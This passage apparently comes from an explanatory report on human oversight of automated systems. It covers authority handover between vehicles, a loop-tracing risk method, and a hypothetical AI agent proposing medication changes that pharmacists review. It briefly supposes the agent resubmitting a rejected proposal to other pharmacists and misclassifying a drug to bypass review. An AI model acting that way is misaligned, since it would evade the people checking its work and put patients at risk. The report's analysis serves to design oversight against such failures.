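Markaj and colleagues tested this in one simulated scenario. The central system sent two vehicles to a transfer point that its information wrongly showed as ready. Under fixed central control, the second vehicle was committed after 12 seconds and both became stuck. Under the new rule, the first vehicle took over the decision after 7 seconds, when it came close enough. Its sensors corrected the central system's information, the second vehicle waited, and both completed their transfers. The result was the same when the simulation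 exchanged messages through a standard industrial interface.

This shows that the rule can work, but not how often it would help or harm. The researchers set the thresholds by hand and assumed that the software assigning authority was reliable. Authority also moved only between two software systems. A central computer can record that its information is 30 seconds old, but no comparable record shows how current a person's understanding is. A system might infer this from where the person has been looking, but having information does not guarantee understanding it. Air France 447's crew had a stall warning and still did not understand that they were stalling.

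### Tracing the loops before anyone uses the system

Designers can find some of these problems on paper. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) draw the person and the machine as separate loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They mark every point where one passes something to the other, ask how that exchange could fail, and trace each failure to its causes and effects.

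In one invented example, a program recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into an airport's schedule. Its recommendation might keep changing, or might take the controller too long to understand. A controller who repeatedly encounters this interface fault may make one of two opposite errors, either starting to ignore the program or following it without understanding it.

For each exchange, an analyst can ask what happens if the receiver lacks information, time or permission. This finds only the failures that someone thinks to ask about, and Larwood and colleagues do not report a trial comparing their method with others. But asking these questions takes little work compared with redesigning a system that a hospital or airport already uses.

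### A pharmacist and an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent reads hospital records and proposes changes to medication orders. A pharmacist reviews each proposal, and the agent changes the order if she approves. The agent proposes halving a patient's dose of blood thinner because a test showed that the kidneys, which clear the drug, were working poorly. But that test is two days old, and a newer one that hasn't reached the agent shows that the kidneys have recovered. At half the dose, the patient could develop a dangerous clot.

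McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, recommend that people should be able to see what an automated partner is doing and what it relies on, and to redirect, stop or override it. Applied to the four parts of control, this gives:

| Part of control | Who holds it | What the pharmacist needs | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensemaking | Both | The old and new doses, the reason, the date of the test and access to newer results | She approves a reasonable-looking dose based on an old test |
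| Decision-making | Both | Time to compare the options, and the choice to approve, amend or reject | She approves by habit |
| Execution ability | Both | A way to correct the order herself if the agent fails | Her decision never reaches the ward |
| Execution authority | Agent, once she approves | Permission to cancel a change before a nurse acts on it, and to suspend the agent | She sees the mistake but has to find someone who may stop it |

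The most urgent fix is to show the test's date and have the agent check for newer tests. If the screen shows only "dose too high for kidney function", even a careful pharmacist cannot tell from it that the test is out of date.

Suppose instead that the pharmacist rejects the proposal, but the agent still has the old result and resubmits the proposal to the next pharmacist. If each pharmacist independently has a 75 per cent chance of catching the error, the chance that at least one of three approves it is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent. A rejection therefore has to stop the agent from resubmitting the proposal until it has new information.

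The pharmacist also has limited time. Suppose the agent makes 200 proposals during an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes four minutes. The pharmacist can check 120 of them, and a colleague on the evening shift checks the other 80. If four of the 200 are wrong and each pharmacist catches three-quarters of the errors, an average of one wrong change a day gets through.

The hospital now changes one allocation to avoid the delay. The agent may carry out a change by itself unless a pharmacist objects within an hour. The pharmacist still checks 120 proposals in time, and the other 80 take effect unchecked.

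| Per day, on average | Pharmacist must approve | Agent acts unless she objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes that wait for the evening shift | 78.4 | 0 |
| Wrong changes that take effect | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The risk from delayed treatment falls, but the risk from wrong treatment more than doubles. The new arrangement does less harm overall only if a wrong change is, on average, less than about 65 times as harmful as delaying a correct one (78.4 divided by 1.2). That might be true of a mild painkiller, but probably not of a blood thinner.

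The name of a setting can hide such a change. Van Tuijn and colleagues call one of their modes "human-approved", although it also acts when the time for a veto runs out. A hospital that bought a system with this label might believe that the system acts only after someone approves.

The hospital could instead divide the changes by risk, much as the naval design does. The agent would make minor changes unless someone objected, while changes to blood thinners would always need approval. This saves time where errors do little harm, but safety then depends on classifying the changes correctly. If the agent classifies them, it can bypass the pharmacist's check by misclassifying a drug. The hospital should set the list of high-risk drugs in advance and not let the agent change it.
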